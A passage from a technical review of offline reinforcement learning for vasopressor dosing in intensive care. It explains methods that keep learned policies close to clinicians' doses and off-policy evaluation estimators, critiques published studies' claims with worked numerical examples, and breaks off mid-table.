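where 𝟙(*u* < 0) is 1 if *u* is negative and 0 otherwise. With κ = 0.5, *V* is the average Q-value of the recorded doses, which is 0.61 in the example. With κ = 0.9, recorded doses that are better than *V* count nine times as much as those that are worse, and *V* rises to 0.67. Only as κ approaches 1 does *V* approach the maximum of 0.90. The Bellman equation then uses *V*(*s′*) in place of the maximum, so the ten lucky records have little influence on earlier states.

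The policy comes from weighted imitation, in which each recorded dose counts in proportion to *e*<sup>β(Q−V)</sup>. For bins, Luo and colleagues derive a formula equivalent to

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_c(a \mid s)\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

where π<sub>c</sub> is the clinician policy. With β = 3, the probabilities for bins 0 to 3 are 25%, 48%, 25% and 2%, so bin 1 is the most likely. With β = 10 they are 13%, 36%, 37% and 14%, and bin 2 is just ahead. Above about 15, bin 3 wins. Implicit Q-learning avoids unseen doses, but a handful of misleading records still count as seen.

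Implicit Q-learning suits continuous doses because it learns values without searching the range of possible doses. Xu and colleagues used it for their continuous kidney treatment and used batch-constrained Q-learning for their binned sepsis doses. When studies use different methods for binned and continuous doses, a difference between the resulting policies may come from how each method keeps recommendations close to clinicians' doses.

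### A comparison on 54,551 intensive care stays

*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* (Chun, 2026) compared imitation, conservative Q-learning and batch-constrained Q-learning on vasopressors alone. The UCLA master's thesis lists one random seed per method, so its results are exploratory. The data were patients' first intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV that lasted at least 24 hours, divided into hourly steps. Doses were grouped into bins of norepinephrine equivalents, and the reward was based mainly on MAP.

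| Policy | Mean dose bin | Support coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.761 | 0.715 |
| Imitation | 0.769 | 0.718 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.759 | 0.715 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 2.104 | 0.418 |

Conservative Q-learning stayed about as close to clinicians' doses as imitation did. The batch-constrained policy had much lower support coverage, and its mean dose bin was nearly three times the clinicians'. Chun calls this policy's departures "conservative" and describes it as staying largely within what clinicians did, but "conservative" fits the way the method restricts its choices, not the doses that resulted.

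A threshold that excludes rare doses can still allow a policy to give patients much more drug overall than clinicians did. In the four-bin example, clinicians' average bin is 0.91, but a batch-constrained policy with a threshold of 0.3 picks bin 2 every time, and every choice passes the threshold.

The policy may also have been undertrained, since it had 10,000 training steps compared with 100,000 for the others. The thesis does not give the threshold or the bin edges, or define support coverage, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Even the clinicians' mean bin of 0.761 seems high for a cohort in which only 18% of stays involved a vasopressor.

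The thesis's estimates of policy value do not show whether the higher doses would help. One estimation method gave −98.0 for imitation, −97.7 for conservative Q-learning and −107.0 for the batch-constrained policy, but Chun reports overlapping confidence intervals and concludes that the estimates did not clearly distinguish the policies.

### Restraint based on uncertainty

A policy can also avoid doses whose Q-values are uncertain. To estimate this uncertainty, *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* relearned the Q-values on 100 random samples of patients, drawn with replacement from 21,189 MIMIC-III stays. With 200 patient states and 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels, there were only 6,000 values to learn, so training took a few minutes. Studies with large neural networks sometimes repeat training only five times.

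The researchers then sorted the treatments in each state into three groups. They accepted treatments whose Q-values were not significantly below the best, rejected those whose Q-values were, and marked the rest as unobserved. Clinicians therefore see a range of options and a warning where records are missing. But the method rejected 69.9% of the decisions that clinicians had made. The statistical test may partly explain this. With 100 Q-values for each treatment, it can reject one that scores lower than another in only about two-thirds of comparisons. Running more repeats would make rejection easier still, even without data from new patients.

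Repeated sampling also cannot reveal a bias present in every sample, such as confounding by indication. The researchers found that this confounding biased their policies towards too little treatment. They reduced it by grouping patients by the combinations of measurements that correlated most strongly with treatment and outcome.

With a continuous dose, the usual approach is to train several Q-networks and distrust doses for which their value estimates differ widely. Kumar and colleagues note that such measures of uncertainty have often been too inaccurate to prevent unsupported doses on their own.

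*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* uses distance as a measure of uncertainty. Before training, the software finds the ten nearest neighbours of each recorded pair of state and dose. It leaves the reward unchanged for the 30% of pairs with the closest neighbours. For the other 70%, it subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Standard implicit Q-learning then runs on the altered rewards. Distance is a natural measure for continuous doses, since 0.21 is closer to 0.20 than to 0.40, but it is harder to define for the grid of 25 fluid and vasopressor combinations used in the sepsis test.

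| MIMIC-III result | Implicit Q-learning | With distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Concordance | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Concordance in the last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Deviation from clinicians' vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |

Overall, the added restraint moved recommended vasopressor doses further from those clinicians gave. The paper treats the higher agreement near the end of a stay as a sign of safety. But that figure includes patients who died, so some of the agreement may be with treatment that failed. The penalty also applies to treatment recorded for unusual patients, even if it was right for them.

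### Dose ceilings and limits on the rate of change

Hard limits are easier to explain to clinicians. A ceiling caps the dose at a fixed value, and a rate limit caps how much the dose can change per hour. Both are simple to apply to a continuous dose, and stepwise dosing has a rate limit built in. They are harder to apply to binned doses, because a rate limit of 0.05 µg/kg/min per hour may be smaller than the gap between the doses two neighbouring bins represent, leaving the policy unable to change the dose.

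It matters whether a designer applies the limit during training or adds it afterwards. Suppose that a patient on 0.05 has a 20% chance of collapsing in the next hour if the dose stays the same. The value after a stable hour is 0.8. After a collapse, it is 0.6 if the policy can jump straight to 0.40, but 0.2 if it can add only 0.1 an hour. Ignoring discounting, waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.76$$

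without the rate limit and 0.68 with it. Suppose also that a small increase now is worth 0.72 either way. A policy trained without the limit waits, because it expects to be able to jump later. If someone then adds the limit, the policy still waits, although a small increase has become the better choice.

Adding a limit to a trained policy creates a new policy that gives different doses. Those doses lead patients into different states, so earlier estimates of the policy's value or safety no longer apply. Researchers have to evaluate the policy again with the limit, or train with the limit in place so that the Q-values account for it. They should also report how often the limit changes a recommendation, because whoever set a dose ceiling has chosen every dose that is reduced to it.

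### When past practice is a poor guide

All the restraints that depend on the records treat a common dose as safer than a rare one, but common doses may still be too high or too low. In the permissive hypotension trial, for example, patients given usual care received more vasopressor than those assigned the lower target, with similar mortality. If a hospital's records resemble that usual care, a policy held close to them will tend to recommend the extra drug too. A stronger penalty or a higher threshold would make it harder for the policy to learn the lower dose.

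Keeping recommendations close to common doses can also give unusual patients the wrong dose. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 similar-looking records come from patients with a heart condition that the state does not include, and that they need half the usual dose. Their clinicians knew this and gave them the lower dose. The policy avoids that dose because it is rare in that state, so the next patient with the condition gets the dose that suited the other 980. This recommendation will score highly on measures of support because the dose is common in that state.

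Copying clinicians' doses can also preserve a slow response to deterioration. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes testing a policy by lowering MAP in ten steps, first alone and then with heart rate and lactate rising as well, and measuring how steeply the policy raises the vasopressor dose in each case. The dose should rise faster when all three worsen together, whether or not clinicians raised it faster in the records.

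## Estimating a policy's value from past records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a dosing policy would perform, using records of patients whom clinicians treated under their own policies. Researchers need this estimate because a policy that stays close to recorded doses may still not improve outcomes, and its own Q-values are often too high. The usual methods reweight past patients, predict outcomes with a model, or combine the two.

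### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling counts some past patients more than others, so that the reweighted group resembles one treated by the new policy. Suppose clinicians raised the dose in 40% of states like the current one, and the policy would always raise it. Each recorded increase then counts 1/0.4, or 2.5 times, and records of any other decision count for nothing. Over a whole stay, the ratios multiply:

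$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_c(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

Here π is the new policy, π<sub>c</sub> is the clinician policy, *n* is the number of patients and *G*<sub>i</sub> is patient *i*'s total discounted reward.

The estimate is right on average if clinicians sometimes gave each dose the policy might choose, if the evaluator knows how often they gave each one, and if the state includes everything that affected both the dose and the outcome. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) calls the last assumption likely to fail in MIMIC-III sepsis data, because clinicians probably used information that the database lacks. The methods below also need this assumption.

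When importance sampling fails, it is typically because its variance is enormous. If the ratio is 2.5 at each of ten decisions, a matching record has a weight of about 9,500, and only about one record in 9,500 matches. With 5,000 patients, the most likely result is that nobody matches and the estimate is zero. If one patient matches and survives, the estimate is 1.9, although the maximum possible value is 1. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried this kind of estimator on MIMIC-III sepsis records, with rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death. Some estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range.

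Evaluators have to estimate the clinician policy with a model, which adds another source of error. Underestimating the clinicians' probability by 20% at each of ten decisions multiplies a record's weight by more than nine. In their 2024 position paper, Luo and colleagues found that such a model tended to make its largest errors where its probabilities were small, which is where the weights are largest. They calibrated the model, a standard correction that brings predicted probabilities closer to observed frequencies, but this pushed more probabilities towards zero and made the largest weights even larger.

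Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's creators used, always gives an estimate between the worst and best recorded outcomes. It relies on the same assumptions as ordinary importance sampling, and has some bias in small samples but less variance. Its typical failure is harder to notice, because the estimate can look reasonable when it depends on very few patients. If only one patient's treatment matches the policy, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

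### Effective sample size

The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted patients would carry about as much information as the weighted ones:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In this invented example, survival scores 1 and death scores −1.

| Patient | Weight | Share of total weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 80% | Survived |
| B | 1 | 5% | Survived |
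| C | 1 | 5% | Survived |
| D | 1 | 5% | Died |
| E | 1 | 5% | Died |

The weights sum to 20 and their squares sum to 260, so the effective sample size is 400/260, or about 1.5. The weighted estimate is 0.8. If patient A had died, the estimate would have been −0.8.

In the 2018 study, Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of patients with nonzero weight. Their learned policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment throughout. A policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action in each state matched only 167.

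The 25 matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group, because a shorter stay includes fewer treatment decisions that could differ from the policy's. This selection can make bad policies look good. When the researchers used a weighted estimator, never giving fluid or vasopressor appeared to be the best policy because only untreated patients counted towards its score, as in the dispute over the AI Clinician.

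A low effective sample size is a clear warning, and *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation* (Volkers, Smit and Krijthe) uses it to judge when importance sampling has become unreliable. A high effective sample size is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable. For example, a policy identical to the estimated clinician policy gives every patient a weight of 1, so its effective sample size equals the number of patients even if the state omits much of what clinicians knew.

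### Predicting outcomes with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights. It trains a model to predict the total future reward under the policy, by repeating the update

$$\hat Q_{k}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, \hat Q_{k-1}\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

over all recorded transitions. This resembles the Bellman equation used in training, but the policy's own dose replaces the maximum over doses. The estimated value is the average of the final Q-values for the policy's first dose, across patients' starting states.

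The method needs no model of the clinician policy, but it assumes that the Q-model is accurate for the doses recommended by the policy being evaluated, including doses that clinicians rarely gave. Its typical failure is extrapolation error with a narrow confidence interval. The interval is narrow because it usually reflects differences between patients and is calculated as if the fitted model were correct.

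*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated random dosing, among other policies, on 500 MIMIC-III patients. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated its value at 0.395 (95% interval 0.379 to 0.411). A second estimator, which also used weights, gave −1.498, although no patient could score below −1. The narrow interval is therefore weak evidence of how well random dosing would work.

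Some researchers switch to fitted Q-evaluation when importance weights become extreme. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for preventing clots in stroke patients. Doctors had prescribed anticoagulants in only 2.5% of cases, but the learned policy recommended them much more often for patients with atrial fibrillation, which produced extreme weights. The study therefore used fitted Q-evaluation as its main method. The resulting estimate is more stable, but it depends on the model's extrapolation because few patients received the recommended drug.

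### Combining weights and predictions

Doubly robust estimation starts with the model's prediction and uses weights to correct its errors. Working backwards from the last decision in a record, it calculates

$$\hat V_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left[\,r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where ρ<sub>t</sub> is the ratio of the policy's probability to the clinicians' at decision *t*, and the term in brackets is the model's error for the recorded dose. The starting values, averaged over patients, give the estimate.

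Suppose there is one decision, survival scores 1 and death scores −1, the model predicts 0.6, and the ratio is 2.5. A patient who received the recommended dose and survived contributes 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.4, or 1.6. One who died contributes 0.6 − 2.5 × 1.6, or −3.4. If 80% of such patients survive, these contributions average 0.6, which matches the model's prediction. With only a few patients, the average may be very different.

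Given enough data, a doubly robust estimate is correct if either the importance sampling ratios or the Q-values are accurate. In sepsis records, both can be wrong. Luo and colleagues found that doubly robust estimates were well above or below the importance sampling estimates, depending on the reward, and described the method as "unrobust" in two ways.

### Agreement over a whole record

A deterministic policy recommends one action in each state, so importance sampling uses a record only if the clinician chose that action every time. How often this happens depends heavily on the action space. In tests by Zou and colleagues, a norepinephrine policy with three bins agreed with clinicians in 56.3% of decisions, and one with ten bins in 13.3%. If agreement at each decision is independent, the shares of ten-decision records that agree throughout are

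$$0.563^{10} \approx 0.003 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.133^{10} \approx 0.000000002$$

Among 20,000 such records, about 64 would match the three-bin policy. The ten-bin policy would need about 600 million records to expect a single match. Real decisions are not independent, because a patient's steady dose may match the policy for hours at a time, so more records will match than these figures suggest. But many of those records will be from stable patients and provide little information about dosing in shock.

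Shorter time steps also make it less likely that a patient's whole record agrees with the policy. With 90% agreement per decision, 53% of patients match the policy for a full day if decisions are four hours apart, but only 8% if they are hourly. Researchers who shorten the steps to keep events in order may therefore find the resulting policy harder to evaluate.

Coarse bins make a policy agree more often with the recorded doses because they ignore differences within a bin. Suppose that 100 similar patients received doses between 0.22 and 0.45 µg/kg/min, which is one bin in the AI Clinician. Of the 80 who received 0.25, 20% died. Of the 20 who received 0.40, 50% died. If a policy picks this bin and displays 0.40, its estimated mortality is the bin's average of 26% instead of 50%, because four-fifths of the matching patients received a much lower dose.

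If a single bin covers every possible dose, all policies agree with clinicians on every decision, so the effective sample size equals the number of patients and all policies have the same estimated value. The estimate is very precise because it no longer depends on what the policy recommends. As bins widen, the evaluation increasingly measures how clinicians choose doses within each bin.

### Smoothing a continuous dose

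If doses are truly continuous, a clinician's dose has zero probability of exactly equalling the policy's. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Policy Evaluation and Optimization with Continuous Treatments*, solve this by giving weight to nearby doses. For a single decision, their estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{\pi(s_i)-a_i}{h}\right)\frac{G_i}{f(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where *f* is the probability density of clinicians' doses in that state, *h* is the width and *K* is a function that is usually largest when the two doses are equal and shrinks as they move apart. If *K* is zero beyond one width and the policy recommends 0.20 µg/kg/min, a width of 0.02 uses patients who received 0.18 to 0.22. A width of 0.10 uses those who received 0.10 to 0.30.

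A wider window includes more patients, which makes the estimate less noisy, but some of their doses may have had different effects from the policy's, which biases it. Kallus and Zhou show that, with *n* patients and a window of width *h*, the bias is proportional to *h*² and the variance to 1/(*nh*), so halving the width cuts the bias to a quarter but doubles the variance. The best width shrinks only with the fifth root of the number of patients, so halving it takes 32 times as many patients.

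In their experiments, this estimator was more accurate than one that first divided the doses into bins. But their analysis covers single decisions, and a course of norepinephrine involves many. If decisions are independent, the window has to contain about 63% of clinicians' doses at each decision for 1% of ten-decision records to stay within it throughout. With a window that wide, the estimator can barely distinguish the policy from ordinary care.

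A policy that draws its dose from a probability distribution does not have to match the clinicians' dose exactly, because the evaluator can use the ratio of the policy's density to the clinicians' density as a weight. But if the policy's distribution is narrow, these ratios can be very large or close to zero, which makes the weights unstable again.

For doses near the limits of the dose range, part of the window extends past those limits. Near zero, for example, it includes negative doses, which nobody received, and this pulls the estimate towards zero. Kallus and Zhou correct for this by rescaling the part of the window inside the range. Many patients also receive exactly zero norepinephrine, so the doses do not form a smooth density there. The evaluator should therefore treat stopping the drug as a separate decision.

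A single width may also be wrong for part of the dose range. *Deep Jump Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Continuous Treatment Settings* (2020) gives a simulated example in which a wide window works well for half of the patients and a narrow one is better for the rest. With a single width, the estimate had either a large error or a large variance. The paper's method divides the dose range into intervals and uses the data to set their widths. For norepinephrine, this could mean narrow intervals where a small change in dose affects outcomes and wide ones where it does not, if the records contain enough patients to tell the difference.

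### Putting different action spaces on one scale

Each action space usually has its own Q-model, and values from different models are not directly comparable. In Zou and colleagues' results, the clinicians' average value was 0.47 under one model and 4.36 under another, although both models used the same reward and evaluated the same care. A policy valued at 4.0 by one model is therefore not necessarily better than a policy valued at 1.3 by another. Even a policy's estimated gain over the clinicians can depend on the model's scale.

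A fair comparison converts every recommendation to a dose in µg/kg/min and evaluates all the policies on the same patients, with the same reward, estimator and clinician model. It also uses one definition of when a recommended dose agrees with the recorded dose. Defining agreement by three wide bins hides most of the differences between a ten-bin policy and a continuous one, while requiring agreement within 0.01 µg/kg/min leaves hardly any records that match either policy. Repeating the evaluation with several widths would show whether the ranking depends on this choice. Sun and Tang similarly converted actions between time steps so that they could test each policy on data with different intervals.

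Changing the estimator can also hide the problem. Zou and colleagues' main version of weighted importance sampling averages the ratios over a stay instead of multiplying them, and they found it stable. Suppose a deterministic policy agrees with nine of a patient's ten doses and would never give the other one. The product of the ratios is zero, so standard importance sampling excludes the record. The average stays well above zero, so the patient's outcome still counts, even if the dose the policy would never give caused it. The averaged version is more stable because it estimates something other than how patients would fare if the policy chose every dose.

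### Testing the estimators on bad policies

A simple way to check an estimator is to apply it to policies that no clinician would use. Luo and colleagues did this on a grid of 25 fluid and vasopressor combinations. The results below use a reward based on an early warning score and death, where higher values are better. The clinicians' actual average was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
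|---|---|---|
| Random | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

Under weighted importance sampling, random treatment scores higher than both the clinicians and conservative Q-learning. Under the doubly robust estimates, every policy scores far higher than the clinicians, and giving everyone the maximum doses scores higher than imitating the clinicians. Giving no drugs, alternating between treatments, and batch-constrained Q-learning all have the same value in the middle column, which could happen if the same one or two patients dominated all three estimates.

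The 2018 study found similar problems with a model-based estimate. The estimate put the learned policy's value at about 70, while the clinicians' 21% mortality corresponded to about 30. Because of discounting, even zero mortality would have scored only about 50. A score of 70 would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in roughly half the usual time. The learned policy still scored higher than clinicians with one doubly robust estimator, but the advantage disappeared with an estimator that did not use the model.

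In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues recommended that researchers examine the weights, evaluate policies that spread their probability over several actions, and keep those policies close to what clinicians do. They also recommended that clinicians review each stage of the work. In 2020, Gottesman and colleagues put clinician review into practice with their check for influential records. If such a record leads to a state in which no similar patient received the dose the policy would give next, they conclude that the policy can't be evaluated from those data.

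The result still depends on what counts as similar. For binned actions, the 2020 paper treats any two different bins as infinitely far apart. With the AI Clinician's bins, an estimate for a dose of 0.23 µg/kg/min could therefore draw on a patient who received 0.44, which is in the same bin, but not on one who received 0.21, which is in a different bin.

### Policies with known probabilities

Pei and colleagues' 2026 study follows the advice to spread probability over several actions. They trained a language model to imitate clinicians and restricted its output to the 25 valid codes for fluid and vasopressor levels. This gives an exact probability for every action, which free text would not. The system draws eight actions from this distribution, and a separately trained Q-model picks the best of them, with a preference for actions on which its two estimates agree. If the imitation model gives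 the top-ranked action a probability of 20%, the chance of drawing it at least once is

$$1 - 0.8^{8} \approx 0.83$$

A formula of this kind gives the final probability of every action, so evaluation does not need repeated simulation.

Knowing the policy's probabilities exactly doesn't stop the weights from growing. If clinicians choose an action 20% of the time and the policy chooses it about 4.2 times as often, ten such decisions give a weight of about 1.6 million. Pei and colleagues limited the ratio at each decision to between one-twentieth and 20, which affected 47% of the ratios. The effective sample size was still only 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. Even a policy trained only to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.5.

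The doubly robust method estimated a value of 0.881 for the new policy and 0.667 for clinicians, while fitted Q-evaluation gave 0.685 and 0.567. Both methods estimate a higher value for the new policy, but the implied benefits are very different. If the average length of stay didn't change, a value of 0.881 would mean mortality fell from the recorded 15.2% to about 2%, while 0.685 would mean it fell to about 13%. Fitted Q-evaluation also implies a mortality of about 19% under the clinicians' own care, so its error there is more than half the size of the improvement it predicts. Both methods use the same Q-model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they used separate models.

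Pei and colleagues used a more promising method at a second hospital, with 571 patients and five vasopressor levels. They evaluated a mixture of the new policy *q* and the clinician policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_c(a \mid s) + \lambda\left[\,q(a \mid s) - \pi_c(a \mid s)\right]$$

The mixture is the clinician policy when λ = 0 and the new policy when λ = 1. From a fixed list, the researchers chose the largest λ that kept the effective sample size at 10% or more of the validation patients at every time step and gave no patient more than 10% of the total weight. The software reduced λ further in any state where a ratio would exceed 20. None of these rules used patients' outcomes, so the researchers could not choose λ to improve the result.

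The mixture's estimated gain over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random dosing, mixed in under the same rules, scored 0.330, the same as clinicians. The constraint made the estimates steadier, but it also moved the policies so close to ordinary care that the data were not enough to distinguish a random policy from the clinicians' own. The result applies only to the mixture, so it does not show how the unmixed policy would perform if a hospital used it.

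### Plots of mortality against agreement

Researchers often plot mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, as Komorowski and colleagues did. The curve is often U-shaped and lowest where the gap is zero, which seems to show that following the policy saves lives.

Patients whose treatment matches the policy can be more or less sick than the others. In an invented example where the dose has no effect on anyone, clinicians and the policy agree on the dose for 90% of patients without shock, who need no vasopressor, and for 30% of patients in shock.

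| | Died when they agreed | Died when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 72 of 720 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Shock | 24 of 60 (40%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Everyone | 96 of 780 (12%) | 64 of 220 (29%) |

Mortality is more than twice as high when clinicians disagree with the policy, although following it would have saved nobody.

In the 2018 study, Gottesman and colleagues drew these plots for their learned policy, random treatment and no treatment. All three produced U-shaped curves, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. With no treatment, the difference between the policy's dose and the actual dose is the dose the patient received, so the curve can reflect only confounding by indication.

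The other policies look the same because the doses are grouped into quantile bins. Most vasopressor doses are low and a few are very high, so on a plot that covers the full range, the typical dose in every bin except the top one is close to zero. Unless a policy recommends the top bin, the difference between the actual and recommended doses therefore nearly equals the actual dose. Bins of equal width would reduce this effect, but nearly all patients would fall in the lowest few. The researchers advised against using such plots at all.

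Withdrawal of treatment from dying patients also distorts these plots. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* cites studies in which 0% to 84% of patients who died in intensive care had life-sustaining treatment withdrawn, and notes that the records do not label these decisions. If clinicians have stopped norepinephrine for a dying patient and the policy recommends 0.40 µg/kg/min, the death will appear in the plot as evidence for the higher dose.

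## A direct comparison of binned, stepwise and continuous norepinephrine dosing

Zou and colleagues trained continuous, binned and stepwise norepinephrine policies on the same patients, so their study comes close to a direct test of how the action space changes a policy. They released the paper in October 2025 for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS and revised it in November. The revised abstract reports "more than 3x expected reward improvements" compared with baselines. That figure is the ratio of two estimated gains, the smaller of which may be zero.

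### What the policies could choose

Zou and colleagues used data from eICU and MIMIC-IV, split 70/15/15 for training, validation and testing. They do not report how many patients they included. All the patients were already receiving norepinephrine, so the policies adjust and wean the drug but never start it. The state includes blood pressure, lactate, two measures of kidney function, fluids, urine output, steroid treatment, the SOFA score, ventilation and dialysis.

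At each step, most of the policies turn vasopressin on or off and set norepinephrine at up to 0.5 µg/kg/min. The continuous policy scores 50 randomly sampled doses. The binned policies choose among 3, 5 or 10 equal-width bins, which makes 6, 10 or 20 combinations with vasopressin. The stepwise policies raise, lower or keep the current dose in steps of 0.05 µg/kg/min, with a maximum change of 0.1 or 0.2, which makes 10 or 18 combinations. Another policy controls only vasopressin and takes the norepinephrine dose as part of the state.

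The ceiling of 0.5 is a particular problem for the vasopressin decision. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study of when to start vasopressin, shares four authors with this one and also used eICU. It reports that clinicians started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.68 µg/kg/min, with a quarter of the patients on 1.35 or more. Clipping makes all doses above 0.5 look the same, so the input to a policy's vasopressin decision would often not show how much norepinephrine the patient was receiving.

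### Two rewards

The simpler reward gives +10 if the patient survives and −10 if not, and adds a small term at every step:

$$r_t = -0.1\,(v_t + 2d_t - 1)$$

Here *v* is 1 if vasopressin is running and 0 if not, and *d* is the norepinephrine dose in µg/kg/min. The reward is 0.1 for a step with neither drug and −0.1 for a step with vasopressin and the maximum norepinephrine dose. Running vasopressin lowers the reward as much as giving norepinephrine at 0.5 µg/kg/min.

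These amounts can outweigh the 10 points for survival because the discount factor is only 0.95. If decisions are an hour apart, survival three days away counts for 0.25 points, and the difference between surviving and dying counts for 0.50. Leaving vasopressin off for those three days earns 1.95 points more than leaving it on. Early in a long stay, a policy could therefore score best by withholding vasopressin even if the drug would certainly save the patient's life.

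Zou and colleagues took their other reward from OVISS. It is a weighted sum of terms for death in hospital, lactate, MAP, the SOFA score and the norepinephrine dose. The estimated values behind the threefold claim must be on this scale, because they exceed 100 and a patient would need to stay for about 1,000 steps to score that much under the simpler reward. Because the OVISS reward mixes several outcomes, a higher total does not necessarily mean that fewer patients would die.

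### The recurrent version

The recurrent model adds memory through an LSTM, a network that carries information from one time step to the next. A patient whose MAP is 66 mmHg after three increases in norepinephrine is in more danger than one whose MAP has been 66 all day on a steady dose, but the two may look the same in a single set of measurements. The model trains on sequences of five steps, using two of them only to build up its memory, and chooses among ten norepinephrine bins.

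During training, the software samples sequences with priorities that depend on mortality, which can distort the Q-values if it oversamples patients who died. Suppose that 30% of patients died and the software is three times as likely to sample a sequence from one of them as from a survivor. Their sequences then make up 56% of the training samples, and every state looks more dangerous than it is unless the training corrects for this.

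### How the policies behaved

The table shows the results for the simpler reward, with the conservative penalty α that Zou and colleagues selected for each model. The last column gives the average difference between the model's Q-values for its own choice and for the clinician's.

| Policy | Penalty α | Decisions with vasopressin | Norepinephrine concordance | Q-value gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
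| Clinicians | – | 38.8% | – | – |
| Vasopressin only | 0.001 | 79.8% | – | 0.028 |
| Continuous | 0.01 | 77.8% | Not reported | 0.185 |
| 3 bins | 0.01 | 76.8% | 56.3% | 0.127 |
| 5 bins | 0 | 96.3% | 26.4% | 0.265 |
| 10 bins | 0 | 92.3% | 13.3% | 0.309 |
| Steps, up to 0.1 | 0.0001 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 0.136 |
| Steps, up to 0.2 | 0 | 97.3% | 11.7% | 0.511 |
| Recurrent, 10 bins | 0 | 100% | 24.5% | 0.456 |

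Narrower bins automatically lower concordance. Choosing bins at random would give 33%, 20% and 10% agreement with 3, 5 and 10 bins. The ten-bin policy's agreement is only about three percentage points above its random baseline. The stepwise policies agree no more often than a random choice among five or nine steps, which would agree roughly 20% or 11% of the time.

Even the 56.3% for three bins is less impressive than it looks, because the lowest bin runs up to 0.167 µg/kg/min. In the MIMIC-IV patients of Kalimouttou and colleagues, the median norepinephrine dose at the onset of shock was 0.12 µg/kg/min, so a rule that always picked the lowest bin would have matched the dose of more than half of them at that point.

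Most of the policies give vasopressin at least twice as often as clinicians did. The recurrent model's 100% may be a fixed setting, since its listed actions include only norepinephrine. The other high figures are puzzling, because the simpler reward penalises vasopressin. Confounding by indication should also make the drug look harmful, since clinicians add it for patients who are getting worse. The vasopressin-only model's average gain is 0.028 points on a scale where survival is worth 10, so it barely distinguishes between giving the drug and withholding it. Small errors in the Q-values could explain the high figures by tipping most decisions towards giving vasopressin.

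### Where the threefold gain comes from

Zou and colleagues estimated the clinicians' value at 112.01 on the OVISS scale. Their estimates were 6.84 points higher for the continuous policy (118.85), 29.50 higher for the ten-bin policy (141.51) and 43.40 higher for the recurrent model.

The gains of 29.50 and 43.40 are 4.3 and 6.3 times the gain of 6.84, which is consistent with "more than 3x". But the estimated value itself is only 19% higher for the ten-bin policy than for the continuous policy.

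A ratio of gains is also unstable when its denominator is small. The 95% interval for the continuous policy's gain runs from −0.8 to 14.2. The ten-bin policy's gain is about twice as large if the true value is 14.2, and 59 times as large if it is 0.5. If the true value is negative, the ratio has no useful meaning. Reporting the difference of 22.66 points, with its own interval, would have avoided this problem.

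How the policies rank against clinicians also depends on the estimator. Ordinary importance sampling gave 89.69 for the continuous policy and 101.13 for the three-bin policy, so both scored below clinicians. The headline result is evidence only about binned and continuous doses, because the stepwise policies were not compared on the OVISS scale. The policy with steps up to 0.2 was left out even though it had the largest Q-value gain.

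### What averaging the weights leaves out

The main estimator weights each patient by the average of the step ratios:

$$\bar w_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where *T*<sub>i</sub> is the number of decisions for patient *i*. Averaging the ratios, instead of multiplying them as the standard method does, can put a harmful policy ahead of clinicians.

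In an invented example, clinicians have a 50% chance of raising the norepinephrine dose in each of two hours. One increase restores blood pressure, but two cause ischaemia. The policy under evaluation raises the dose in both hours.

| Two decisions | Patients | Survived | Product of ratios | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
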